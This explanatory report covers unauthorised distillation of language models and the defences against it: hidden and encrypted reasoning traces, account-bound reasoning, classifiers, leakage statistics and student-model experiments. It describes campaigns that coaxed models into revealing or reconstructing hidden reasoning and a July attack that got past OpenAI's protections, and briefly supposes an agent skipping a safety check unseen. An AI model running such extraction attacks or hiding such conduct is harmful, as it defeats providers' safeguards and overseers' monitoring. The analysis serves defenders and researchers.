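# Hiding model reasoning and watermarking outputs as defences against distillation

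## What can a competitor learn from a model's responses?

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often distil their own large, expensive models into small, cheap ones that behave much like them. They can also distil another company's model, because companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their language models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send in text and receive the model's response. These companies' terms of service generally forbid customers to build a competing model from those responses, and distillation that breaks the provider's terms is called unauthorised distillation.

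A provider can try to prevent distillation by hiding the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers, or try to detect it by putting a statistical watermark in the text that the model returns. How well either defence works depends on what the competitor wants from the responses, which contain several kinds of useful information.

### From teacher to student

Distillation goes back to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who according to Quanta Magazine wanted to compress a cumbersome group of models into one. They trained the single model, the student, to copy more than the final choices of the group, its teacher. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the technical sense, distillation trains the student to match those probabilities.

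Customers of an API don't get to see them, or not enough of them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open Olmo models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, therefore thinks "synthetic data" is the better name for what happens today: a developer sends prompts to a stronger model, saves the responses and trains its own model to reproduce them. This kind of training is supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and a saved response of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, it adjusts the student so as to lower

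loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token at position t, given everything before it. The loss would reach zero only if the student were certain to write exactly what the teacher wrote. Each token is a small lesson, so a response of 10,000 tokens contains a great many more of them than a one-line answer.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes next. The student tries a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The student trains on its own text in this stage, but RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce. A student that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has only about a 15% chance of at least one success in a batch of 16. If the student first imitates a teacher, a step researchers call a cold start, and its success rate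 rises to one in five, that chance rises to 97%.

One API response can contain the following, and the parts differ a lot in what they offer a student:

- The final answer. For an essay or a computer program this is already rich material to imitate. For a mathematics problem it may be one number, which is enough to check the student's attempts against but shows little of how to get there.
- The reasoning trace, meaning the step-by-step text that the model wrote before answering (also called its chain of thought), or a shorter reasoning summary in its place. A trace shows the student how to work through a problem, wrong turns and checks included. A summary gives the outline of the approach.
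- Tool calls, the model's requests to run code, search the web or edit a file. They show which action to take after which result. Where the customer's own software carries out the calls, the provider has to send them in readable form.
- Token counts, which providers report because customers pay by the token. There is nothing here to imitate. At most the counts show how long the teacher worked on a problem, which could help in sorting problems by difficulty.

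Reasoning and tool calls are most useful together. On the Interconnects podcast in July 2026, Lambert called the combination "perfect" data for starting to train a model as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with tools.

### Text, grades and tasks

Besides supplying text to imitate, the teacher can grade the student's own attempts or write new tasks for the student to train on. The public debate tends not to distinguish these uses, although hiding reasoning and watermarking outputs affect them quite differently.

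The most familiar use of a model's responses is to train another model to imitate them. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body for frontier AI developers, treats the extraction of reasoning traces as one of the most urgent forms of imitation. It describes attackers who collect prompts together with the model's answers and reasoning, and others who submit draft reasoning and ask the model to criticise and improve it. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also includes the use of a strong model to remove errors and duplicates from training data that the competitor already has.

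A competitor can also use the teacher to grade the student's work. It sends the student's attempt to the teacher with a rubric (a list of criteria) and uses the resulting score as the reward in RL. CNAS points out that some grading requires a very capable model, such as judging whether a whole codebase was converted correctly into another programming language, while verifying that 1 + 2 = 3 does not. The Frontier Model Forum describes an indirect version, in which a competitor trains a separate model to tell the teacher's responses from the student's, then rewards the student when that model mistakes its responses for the teacher's.

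A competitor can also get RL tasks from a model's responses. RL needs many problems, each with a way to check the result, and a strong model can write the problem, a reference solution and the tests.

Imitation requires long responses, which give the provider reasoning to hide and enough text to watermark. A grade can be a single digit, which is too short to watermark and which the competitor still receives if the grader's reasoning is hidden. The Forum also reports competitors asking the grader to explain its method at length, in which case they are collecting long text again. Tasks written by the model can run to pages, so a provider could watermark them. But in RL the student learns from its own attempts at a task and doesn't learn to reproduce the task's wording, so little of the watermark should reach it. Hiding reasoning doesn't protect tasks either, because the task is the final answer.

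### What Anthropic says it found

The most detailed public account of the practice comes from Anthropic, which has a direct interest in it. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the requests sought, according to Anthropic |
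|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning across varied tasks; grading by rubric; inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; computer use; computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding; tool use and orchestration |

Anthropic reports all three uses of a teacher in campaigns to distill Claude. It says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers by rubric, so that Claude served as the reward model for RL. DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step, which produces text that resembles a reasoning trace but isn't the original. Moonshot, in a later phase, tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's actual traces. Anthropic says such campaigns seek either responses for direct training or the tens of thousands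 of unique tasks that RL requires. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It did not publish the underlying records. TechInformed reported that none of the three laboratories had responded publicly at the time of publication.

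In its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic alleges further campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. By Anthropic's account, Alibaba told Claude in each request, using a fixed instruction, to write out its reasoning before the answer, and turned the results into fine-tuning data for its Qwen models. Another laboratory, Zhipu, used Claude to judge outputs, clean up harvested reasoning and write tasks with solutions and tests.

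Most replies have come from the Chinese government, in response to accusations from Washington. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale for its new model, Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that nobody had shown evidence for this. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and in the same statement called distillation widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). After several US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation in September, the ministry called the accusation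 groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The ministry has a point about how common the practice is. Lambert, in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, quotes a court exchange in which OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, and Musk answered "Partly". Lambert would keep the word "distillation" for the ordinary technique and use "API abuse" for using false identities and tricks to extract hidden reasoning.

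### How much does distillation contribute?

Nobody has publicly measured how much the collected responses improved the accused laboratories' models. CNAS thinks the effect is large, but says outsiders can't measure it because they would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, and they have neither the model nor the data. As indirect evidence, it points out that well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market keep paying for these campaigns, which it thinks would be a "remarkable strategic error" if they got nothing for it. It also cites Chinese researchers' remarks about reliance on shortcuts and the relative weakness of China's industry for expert-written training data. This evidence shows that laboratories find the responses worth having, but not how much worse their models would be without them.

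CNAS also argues from the volume of data, but its arithmetic is wrong. In February, Lambert had estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used for the supervised fine-tuning of its R1 model, and writes that the total would exceed that figure "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three laboratories. An equal third would be roughly 8 to 21 times as large. But the shares were far from equal, and on Lambert's assumption DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning dataset.

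Lambert therefore judged the effect on DeepSeek's next model negligible. He thought the volume for the other two was substantial (for comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens) but still doubted that it was crucial. The September figures weaken at least his judgement about DeepSeek. Anthropic now attributes over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, about eighty times the number Lambert considered.

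Lambert's more general doubt concerns RL. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that distillation helps mainly in supervised fine-tuning, and he expects the benefit to shrink as RL accounts for more of a model's final performance, since RL has to run on the student's own attempts. The strongest model is also not reliably the best teacher. Researchers who build open fine-tuning datasets have repeatedly tried to replace an old teacher, QwQ-32B, with stronger ones and failed to get better students, and nobody has established why. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert wrote that distillation contributed to that model "at most to a relatively small degree", and he later noted that Fable 5 probably arrived too late to have been its teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils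 from other models, makes much the same case. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 by RL alone, without initial supervised fine-tuning (a "cold start"), which worked but was less efficient and a bit odd.

Ben Thompson holds nearly the opposite view. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* he argues that the growth of RL has made distillation more valuable, because laboratories can use frontier models as teachers instead of building training environments from scratch. Lambert took this to mean using them as graders, and answered that a large RL run involves tens of millions of attempts, which would make grading through an API "insanely expensive" and slow. He also doubted that an outside grader would beat a smaller one tailored to the job. Expense looks like the weakest of these objections. At $5 per million input tokens, the price Thompson quotes for OpenAI's Sol model, reading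 30 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each would cost about $3 million, and attempts five times as long about $15 million, before any charge for the grader's output. A laboratory with a frontier budget could probably afford that.

Thompson may be right about tasks. Lambert and the Zyphra researcher both say that the hard part of RL is getting good problems and environments that a model can't cheat. According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba used Claude to help develop RL environments, and Xiaomi used it to rebuild developers' working environments from saved conversations. If Lambert and the Zyphra researcher are right about the bottleneck, this kind of help could matter more than its share of the traffic suggests, but no one has quantified its effect.

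The closest thing to a measurement comes from open models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares DeepSeek-R1 with "students", which are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. R1 scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a laboratory needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not by the tenfold that would close the gap with the richest companies. It calls this guess weak. DeepSeek could also train these students on R1's complete reasoning, which API customers usually can't see.

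The two camps agree on that advantage. Lambert, despite his doubts, thinks that responses without the reasoning tokens would be very hard to train on. Providers hide the trace to keep those tokens from competitors, and this has to succeed before the response goes out, because a provider can't take back a trace that a competitor has saved. With a watermark, the competitor still gets the text and can train on it, but the provider hopes to detect that use afterwards, in copied text or in the student model itself. This would be a new kind of evidence, since IP addresses and account records can tie a laboratory to the collecting of responses but reveal little about which model, if any, it trained on them.

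## How do companies hide their models' reasoning, and does it stay hidden?

OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning traces since it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The launch post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, gave monitoring as the main reason. OpenAI hoped to read the traces for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user, and thought this would work only if the model could write its thoughts unaltered. It therefore didn't want to train the traces to obey content rules or please readers, and it didn't want users to see traces without that training. The post also listed user experience and "competitive advantage", which presumably includes preventing distillation.

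ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary of the trace. API customers got neither the trace nor a summary, only a count of the reasoning tokens, which they paid for at the same rate as the tokens in the answer.

Four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download, under a licence that permits distillation, and its own API returned the full trace with the answer. This weakened the commercial case for secrecy, because anyone can now generate traces of R1's quality without breaking any terms. A company that hides its traces therefore protects only what its model does better than the best open one, though for a company at the frontier that may still be a lot. OpenAI responded in February 2025 by showing more detailed summaries in ChatGPT, but kept the raw trace hidden.

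Google and Anthropic were more open at first, but both began summarising traces in May 2025, within days of each other. Google's first reasoning model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash from December 2024, displayed its trace in AI Studio, the company's site for developers. Google replaced these traces with summaries in May. Anthropic showed the full trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its release in February 2025, saying that visible reasoning helps users trust the model and researchers study it. But it called the feature a research preview and left open what later models would show. With Claude 4, in May, Anthropic began using a smaller model to condense long traces. It said that only about 5% of traces were long enough to need this, and that customers who required raw traces could ask its sales team for access.

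Customers' software could easily miss the change. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Extended thinking*, said in August 2025 that Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 behaved differently but used exactly the same response format. A program that had been saving full traces from the "thinking" part of each response would keep saving text from the same place, but for long traces that text was now a summary.

By 2026 providers were openly citing distillation as a reason for hiding reasoning. In February Anthropic announced that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's responses less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. The Frontier Model Forum now says that companies running reasoning models typically hide the full trace. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety, because a student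 model trained on them may pick up skills useful for hacking. Anthropic likewise warns that other companies have released distilled models without adequate safeguards.

This safety argument is a reasonable case for hiding traces about breaking into computers, but the companies hide traces about everything. They could answer that skill at ordinary programming carries over to hacking, which is probably true, and that sorting traces by danger is hard. Still, hiding all traces also serves their commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell how much weight the companies give to each reason.

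### What the APIs return in late 2026

The three companies' APIs return roughly the same things: a readable answer, a reasoning summary if the customer asks for one, a count of the reasoning tokens, and the full reasoning in encrypted form. The companies send customers this encrypted reasoning because the model keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's software has to send the whole conversation back each time. An agent that repairs a program may need fifty requests, one for each tool call. Without its earlier reasoning, it would have to work out its plan again after each call.

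A provider can store the reasoning on its own servers, but some customers don't allow a provider to keep their data. Encryption gets around this:

1. The customer sends a prompt. The model reasons about it and decides that it needs a tool call, for instance to run a program's tests.
2. The API returns the tool call in readable form, together with an encrypted block that contains the full reasoning.
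3. The customer's software runs the tests. It sends back the conversation so far, the test results and the encrypted block, which it must leave unchanged.
4. The provider decrypts the block on its own servers, and the model continues with its earlier reasoning available.

Anthropic puts the encrypted copy in a field called a signature, which accompanies each block of reasoning. Since May 2025, OpenAI has offered encrypted reasoning to customers who want it to store nothing. For other customers, it can store the reasoning between requests. Google calls its encrypted blocks thought signatures. Starting with Gemini 3, released in November 2025, its API has rejected certain requests that involve tools if the customer's software doesn't send the signature back.

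During 2026 the providers also began to restrict where an encrypted block will work. Anthropic has published the most detail, under the name "preserved thinking":

- The conversation before the block must stay as it was. Anthropic's help page for customers, which Anthropic wrote to explain the change, says that for affected accounts the API returns an error if someone has modified the earlier messages, the list of tools or the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives the model). According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the rule covers API accounts created after 31 August 2026.
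- The block must come from the right account. Anthropic's *Release notes* say that reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or in one linked to it.
- Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, as 许 also reports.
- The account that produced the block must still be in good standing. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API can leave the block out, and the model then answers without it.

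OpenAI has a similar rule. The blogger O'Shei (2026) explains in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that its API ties protected reasoning to the messages that came before it and drops the reasoning if the customer edits one of them. These rules exist because encryption alone had not been enough to keep the reasoning hidden.

### The July campaign against OpenAI

In 2026, outside researchers and the operators of a distillation campaign both found ways to recover hidden reasoning from commercial models. OpenAI disclosed the campaign on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company says the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations.

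Johnson (2026) reports the scale of the attack in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, on the security news site CyberScoop. OpenAI noticed low-level activity from 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the operation.

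The 16,000 prompts were attempts, and it isn't public how many of them worked. Even if all of them did, they would have yielded little data by the standards of distillation. At 25,000 tokens of reasoning each, the upper end of what Nathan Lambert assumed for an exchange with Claude, the prompts from those two days would have produced 400 million tokens, about 6% of what DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1's fine-tuning. But the campaign lasted for most of July and was still growing when OpenAI stopped it. A competitor may also value a few genuine reasoning traces from a frontier model more than a large number of ordinary responses.

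The number of users is perhaps the more worrying figure, since they averaged only four prompts each over the two days. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account, though over a longer period. An account that sends four odd prompts doesn't stand out much, so a provider has to recognise the pattern across thousands of accounts.

OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of this activity to individuals working on behalf of a competitor, Moonshot AI, and said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. Some coverage left out this qualification. The summary above Semafor's article *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) says OpenAI alleged that Moonshot "used wide-scale distillation". Johnson points out that OpenAI's post cites no technical evidence for the attribution. When CyberScoop asked for more, OpenAI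 declined "for security reasons".

That is a fair reason to withhold some details, since explaining how a company identified its attackers would help future attackers avoid being identified. But it leaves outsiders with only OpenAI's word, and OpenAI competes with Moonshot. The public evidence that somebody ran a large extraction campaign is much stronger than the evidence about who ran it.

The researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, after the company had shut the campaign down. The measures of late July had therefore probably stopped the operators without fully fixing the vulnerability. OpenAI has since fixed the bug, tightened its controls on new accounts and extended its network monitoring. It also said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability, and shared information about the incident with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

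### How much less leaks now?

Both Anthropic and OpenAI then published figures on how far they had reduced the leakage. Anthropic published its figures on 12 October in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Besides the restrictions on encrypted blocks, the company now runs a two-stage classifier that looks for and blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and it limits accounts that keep trying. 许 reports that Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some within two hours of their first attack.

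OpenAI followed on 20 November with a comparison of GPT-6 Astra, from September, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. It had trained the newer model to resist extraction and added classifiers that check requests and responses, including the model's tool calls.

| Provider | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | reasoning that distillers extract from Claude | 100 (baseline) | about 1 to 10 |
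| OpenAI | success of test attacks on reasoning from earlier prompts | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | success of test attacks on reasoning from the current prompt | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Several reports give OpenAI's figures for earlier prompts. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from a Japanese news site, says these are averages over internal tests. The figures for the current prompt come from DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a short, AI-written Chinese news item, so they warrant a little more caution. The item also says that OpenAI used six attacking models in the tests.

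Anthropic estimates how much reasoning real distillers still get, while OpenAI reports how often an attack works when OpenAI tries it on its own model. Anthropic's estimate can fall because attacks fail more often, because Anthropic has banned the attackers, or because they have switched to another provider. OpenAI's rate reflects only the first of these. The reductions of 99% for Anthropic and 99.6% for OpenAI (from 54.0% to 0.2%) therefore don't show that OpenAI's defence is slightly better.

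Anthropic's estimate is also based only on the extraction that the company recognises, so attacks that get past its classifier may well be missing from the count. The company writes that "early evidence suggests" the reduction, and it published the estimate six weeks after the cut-off date for new accounts, which gave attackers little time to adapt.

Press coverage mostly kept the numbers but changed what they referred to. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens, which is a 90 to 99% cut. The headline of Abdullahi's *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (2026) gives only the favourable end, "up to 99%". Anthropic added to the confusion, because the short description of its post says that it reduced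 "the rate of distillation" by more than 90%. A 90% cut in extracted reasoning doesn't imply a 90% cut in training on answers, tool calls or grades.

OpenAI's test is cleaner, though OpenAI chose the attacks. If each attempt succeeds independently at the measured rate p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for each trace. This number rose from about 2 to 500 for reasoning from earlier prompts, and from about 4 to 111 for reasoning from the current prompt. Because an attacker can choose the easier route, the number of attempts needed rose from about 2 to 111, or about 60-fold. The figures for earlier prompts alone would suggest a 270-fold increase.

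If 54.0% of the 16,000 prompts in the July campaign had succeeded, the operators would have collected about 8,600 traces. At a success rate of 0.9%, they would have collected 144, and at four prompts per account, they would have used up about 28 accounts for each trace. These figures are only illustrative because OpenAI's tests didn't replay the campaign, but they suggest why a low success rate and quick bans work better together than either does alone.

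This arithmetic is weak because it relies on an average. A rate of 0.2% could mean that every attack works once in 500 attempts, or that one attack in 500 works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds that attack can use it at scale until the provider notices, which seems to be roughly what happened in July. An average over attacks the provider already knows can't show which case is true.

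These figures measure how much reasoning leaks, not how good the rival models are. Even if 99% of the reasoning stays hidden, a competitor's model could lose far less than 99% of the benefit, partly because the campaigns are so large. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. If each had carried 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, a 99% cut would still leave 15 to 38 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is more than twice the size of R1's fine-tuning set. The calculation is crude, because many of those tokens weren't hidden reasoning, but it shows that the remaining 1% can be enough to train on.

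The competitor also has substitutes for the hidden reasoning. It still receives the answers, tool calls and any summaries, and it can get full traces from open models. It can also try to rebuild the missing reasoning from this material. Whether these substitutes are good enough depends on how much a student model gains from the exact trace. Both companies have trained student models with and without full traces and report that full traces gave better results.

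### What hiding costs the customers

The restrictions on encrypted reasoning also affect developers who have no interest in distillation. Developers often remove old messages when a conversation becomes too long for the model, update the system prompt, or give an agent a new tool halfway through a task. Under Anthropic's rule, such an edit now produces an error if it changes anything before a saved block of reasoning, so an application that worked in August may stop working when its developer opens a new account.

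Anthropic offers affected customers a setting that drops the invalid blocks so the request goes through. The model then loses its earlier reasoning and may have to work through the same problem again, at the customer's expense. Claude Fable 5.2 in fast mode costs $80 per million output tokens, so regenerating 20,000 tokens of reasoning costs $1.60. That isn't much for one conversation, but an agent that trims its history every few steps could incur the charge many times in a single task.

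OpenAI's API drops the reasoning automatically, which is easier on developers at first because the request works and they don't have to rewrite any code. But without an error to alert them, they may not notice the loss and may find only that the agent has become slower or more forgetful.

Customers also lose some freedom to move their work. Anthropic defines an account as the customer's organisation on its own API, the AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and the Google Cloud project on the version of Claude that Google manages. A company that keeps a second cloud provider in reserve for outages may therefore be able to move a conversation there but not its reasoning, unless the accounts are linked.

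许 reports that since 24 September Anthropic has again been billing customers for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. The charges are meant to make repeated extraction attempts expensive. Under this limit, a customer who sends a million legitimate requests a month could be billed for almost 1,000 that were wrongly blocked.

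An average customer will hardly notice this. The errors will probably fall disproportionately on people who build debugging tools or study how models explain themselves, because their requests look more like extraction than a request to translate a menu does.

According to 许, Anthropic admits to most of these drawbacks. It acknowledges that some developers have to update their integrations, that the classifier sometimes blocks the wrong request, and that billing for blocked requests affects legitimate users whose requests too closely resemble the ones it is meant to block. It also says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At the fast-mode prices for Fable 5.2, a trillion tokens would bring in between $16 million and $80 million, depending on the mix of input and output. These are high estimates, because ordinary prices are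 lower.

Anthropic's broader reply is that the industry's incentives discourage defences. Distillers are paying customers and defences are expensive, so doing nothing is the easy option for any single provider. If other providers don't follow Anthropic, distillers can move to a less protected model, and Anthropic says it published its methods partly to persuade those providers that a defence is feasible. The argument is sound, but it also means the 90 to 99% figure may overstate the industry's gain, because some of the extraction that stopped at Anthropic may have continued elsewhere.

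### Paying for reasoning that nobody outside can check

The oldest objection to hidden reasoning is that customers can't inspect what they pay for. The programmer Simon Willison raised it the day OpenAI released o1-preview, writing that developers depend on seeing how a model handles a prompt and that hiding key details of this felt like "a big step backwards". Developers who used Gemini made a similar complaint when Google removed the reasoning traces from AI Studio in 2025, because they had used the traces to find out why a prompt failed.

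O'Shei applies the objection to agents. He concedes that a trace isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and a customer who can read it may stop the agent before it deletes something. Without the trace, a bad process runs longer before anyone notices. This seems right, and it matters more as customers leave agents to work alone for hours. Summaries help only in part, because if an agent considers skipping a safety check and the summary leaves that out, the customer has no way of knowing.

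Hiding reasoning also creates a billing problem. In *CoIn* (2025), Guoheng Sun and colleagues pointed out that hidden reasoning can make up most of what a customer pays for, yet the customer cannot confirm that the tokens exist. A provider could overstate the count or pad the reasoning with worthless text. They showed that such overcharging is possible and proposed a way to audit it, but did not claim that any provider overcharges this way.

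Outside researchers are worse off than customers, who can at least judge a model by whether it works for them. To check whether a frontier model's stated reasoning matches what the model actually does, researchers need the exact trace, because a summary written by a second model adds its own omissions to those in the trace. Many researchers study open models instead, but their findings may not hold for stronger closed models.

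OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that hiding its model's reasoning trace had disadvantages, and said it would partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. Logan Kilpatrick of Google told developers who complained that he saw the value of raw traces and that Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. Anthropic offered an arrangement through its sales team.

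OpenAI's original argument about monitoring is the best of these answers because it doesn't depend on distillation. If users read every trace, a company will be tempted to train the traces to look good, which makes them less useful as warnings. But a company could show the traces without training them this way, as Anthropic came close to doing with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. And if the traces are useful warnings, it is odd to hide them from a customer whose files the agent is changing.

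Giving full traces to selected outsiders would answer part of the objection at little risk, because a few evaluators under contract are very unlikely to train a rival model on what they read. In 2025, OpenAI let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read GPT-5's reasoning while testing the model. But this doesn't help ordinary customers, and the provider decides who gets access and for how long.

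## How much less does a student model learn from summaries than from full reasoning?

In the experiments closest to what a competitor would do, student models trained on reasoning summaries scored 73 to 89% as high as those trained on full reasoning. These figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an interest in showing that hiding reasoning works. An independent experiment found a much larger loss in mathematics and none in programming, but it removed more of the reasoning than the providers do.

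A simple way to compare such results is the retained score:

retained score = D / F

Here D is the student's score under the defence and F is its score without the defence, which in these experiments means with full reasoning. A retained score of 1 means the defence gave no protection, and 0.5 means it halved the student's score.

The retained score ignores what the student could already do before it saw any of the teacher's text. Suppose a student starts at 60%, and would reach 80% with full traces but only 70% with summaries. Its retained score is 0.875, which looks like weak protection, yet the summaries withheld half of what the traces would have added. The share of the gain withheld is

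W = (F − D) / (F − B)

where B is the starting score. Since B can't be below zero, W is always at least 1 minus the retained score, as long as the full traces helped at all. So a retained score of 0.875 means that the defence withheld at least 12.5% of the gain, and possibly all of it.

### Removing the working from the answer

The independent experiment comes from Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, which compares nine ways of altering a model's responses to hinder distillation. The test of removing reasoning went as follows:

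1. The teacher, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests.
2. Jiang made a second version of these answers without the working. A mathematics answer shrank to its result, such as "42", and a program lost its explanatory comments.
3. Jiang fine-tuned one copy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the complete answers and another on the stripped ones, with identical settings.
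4. Both students took the same three tests.

| Test | Complete answers | Working removed | Retained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 competition mathematics problems) | 67.8% | 31.4% | 0.46 |
| HumanEval+ (164 short Python functions) | 91.5% | 93.9% | 1.03 |
| MT-Bench (80 conversations, which a model marks out of 10) | 8.20 | 7.74 | 0.94 |

The rise in programming is four more problems out of 164, which is well within chance. Jiang suggests that programming scores held up because code contains its own reasoning, so a student that copies a working function also copies the method. This is plausible, but the programming answers were also altered less, since they lost their comments and kept everything that makes the program run.

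The student solved 182 fewer mathematics problems, a fall far too large to be chance. But this result is a poor guide to what happens when OpenAI or Anthropic hides a trace, because Jiang ran the teacher in its non-thinking mode, in which the model writes no separate reasoning before it answers. The steps that Jiang removed were part of the visible answer. Commercial providers leave those in, so a customer who asks Claude to solve an equation and explain the solution still gets the explanation.

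Jiang also tested the teacher's own responses on MATH-500 with the working removed, and the score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which Jiang treats as the harm the defence would do to ordinary users. But MATH-500 marks only the final answer, so removing the steps before a correct answer shouldn't change the mark. Either the stripping often damaged the final answer too, or the teacher had to answer without working anything out. If the same thing happened to the training data, the student learned from many wrong or unusable answers, and 0.46 overstates the effect of the missing steps.

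Jiang writes that the student ended up substantially worse at mathematics than before the training, probably because it had learned to skip the intermediate steps. Even if the stripped answers were sound, a competitor that tested its model would notice this, throw the data away and go back to the earlier version. It would gain nothing from the teacher's mathematics and lose the cost of collecting the data, but its model would be no worse than before. Jiang doesn't report the starting score, so it is unclear how much the complete answers had helped, if at all.

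The same paper's test of a milder cut may be more informative about summaries. When Jiang cut off every response after 512 tokens, the student scored 64.4% on MATH-500, a retained score of 0.95. With a limit of 1,024 tokens it scored 67.4%, practically the same as with no limit. The 512-token limit did cut off some solutions, because it lowered the teacher's own mathematics score by 13%. So a student can apparently still learn to solve problems step by step when a fair number of its training solutions are missing their endings. Jiang's other defences, which included rewording the answers and planting errors in them, also left the retained score in mathematics at 0.93 or higher.

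These solutions were short, though, and Jiang tested only one pair of models, both from the Qwen family. A frontier model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers a hard question. We can't tell from Jiang's experiment whether a summary of that much reasoning is nearly as good as the original.

### Training on summaries

Anthropic and OpenAI can answer this question for their own models, because they have both the traces and the summaries. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher. According to 许, a student trained on the model's full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. The benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model has to find and change the relevant code, and tests check whether the change works.

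In OpenAI's computer security experiment, the teacher was a model that 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) describes as "Astra-class". OpenAI had the teacher carry out programming and defensive security tasks. It then fine-tuned one copy of a starting model on the teacher's full traces and another copy on the reasoning summaries that a customer would see, and gave both a light round of RL with rewards for correct answers. OpenAI used two security benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as the programs used in browsers.

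| Experiment | Test | Full traces | Summaries | Retained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
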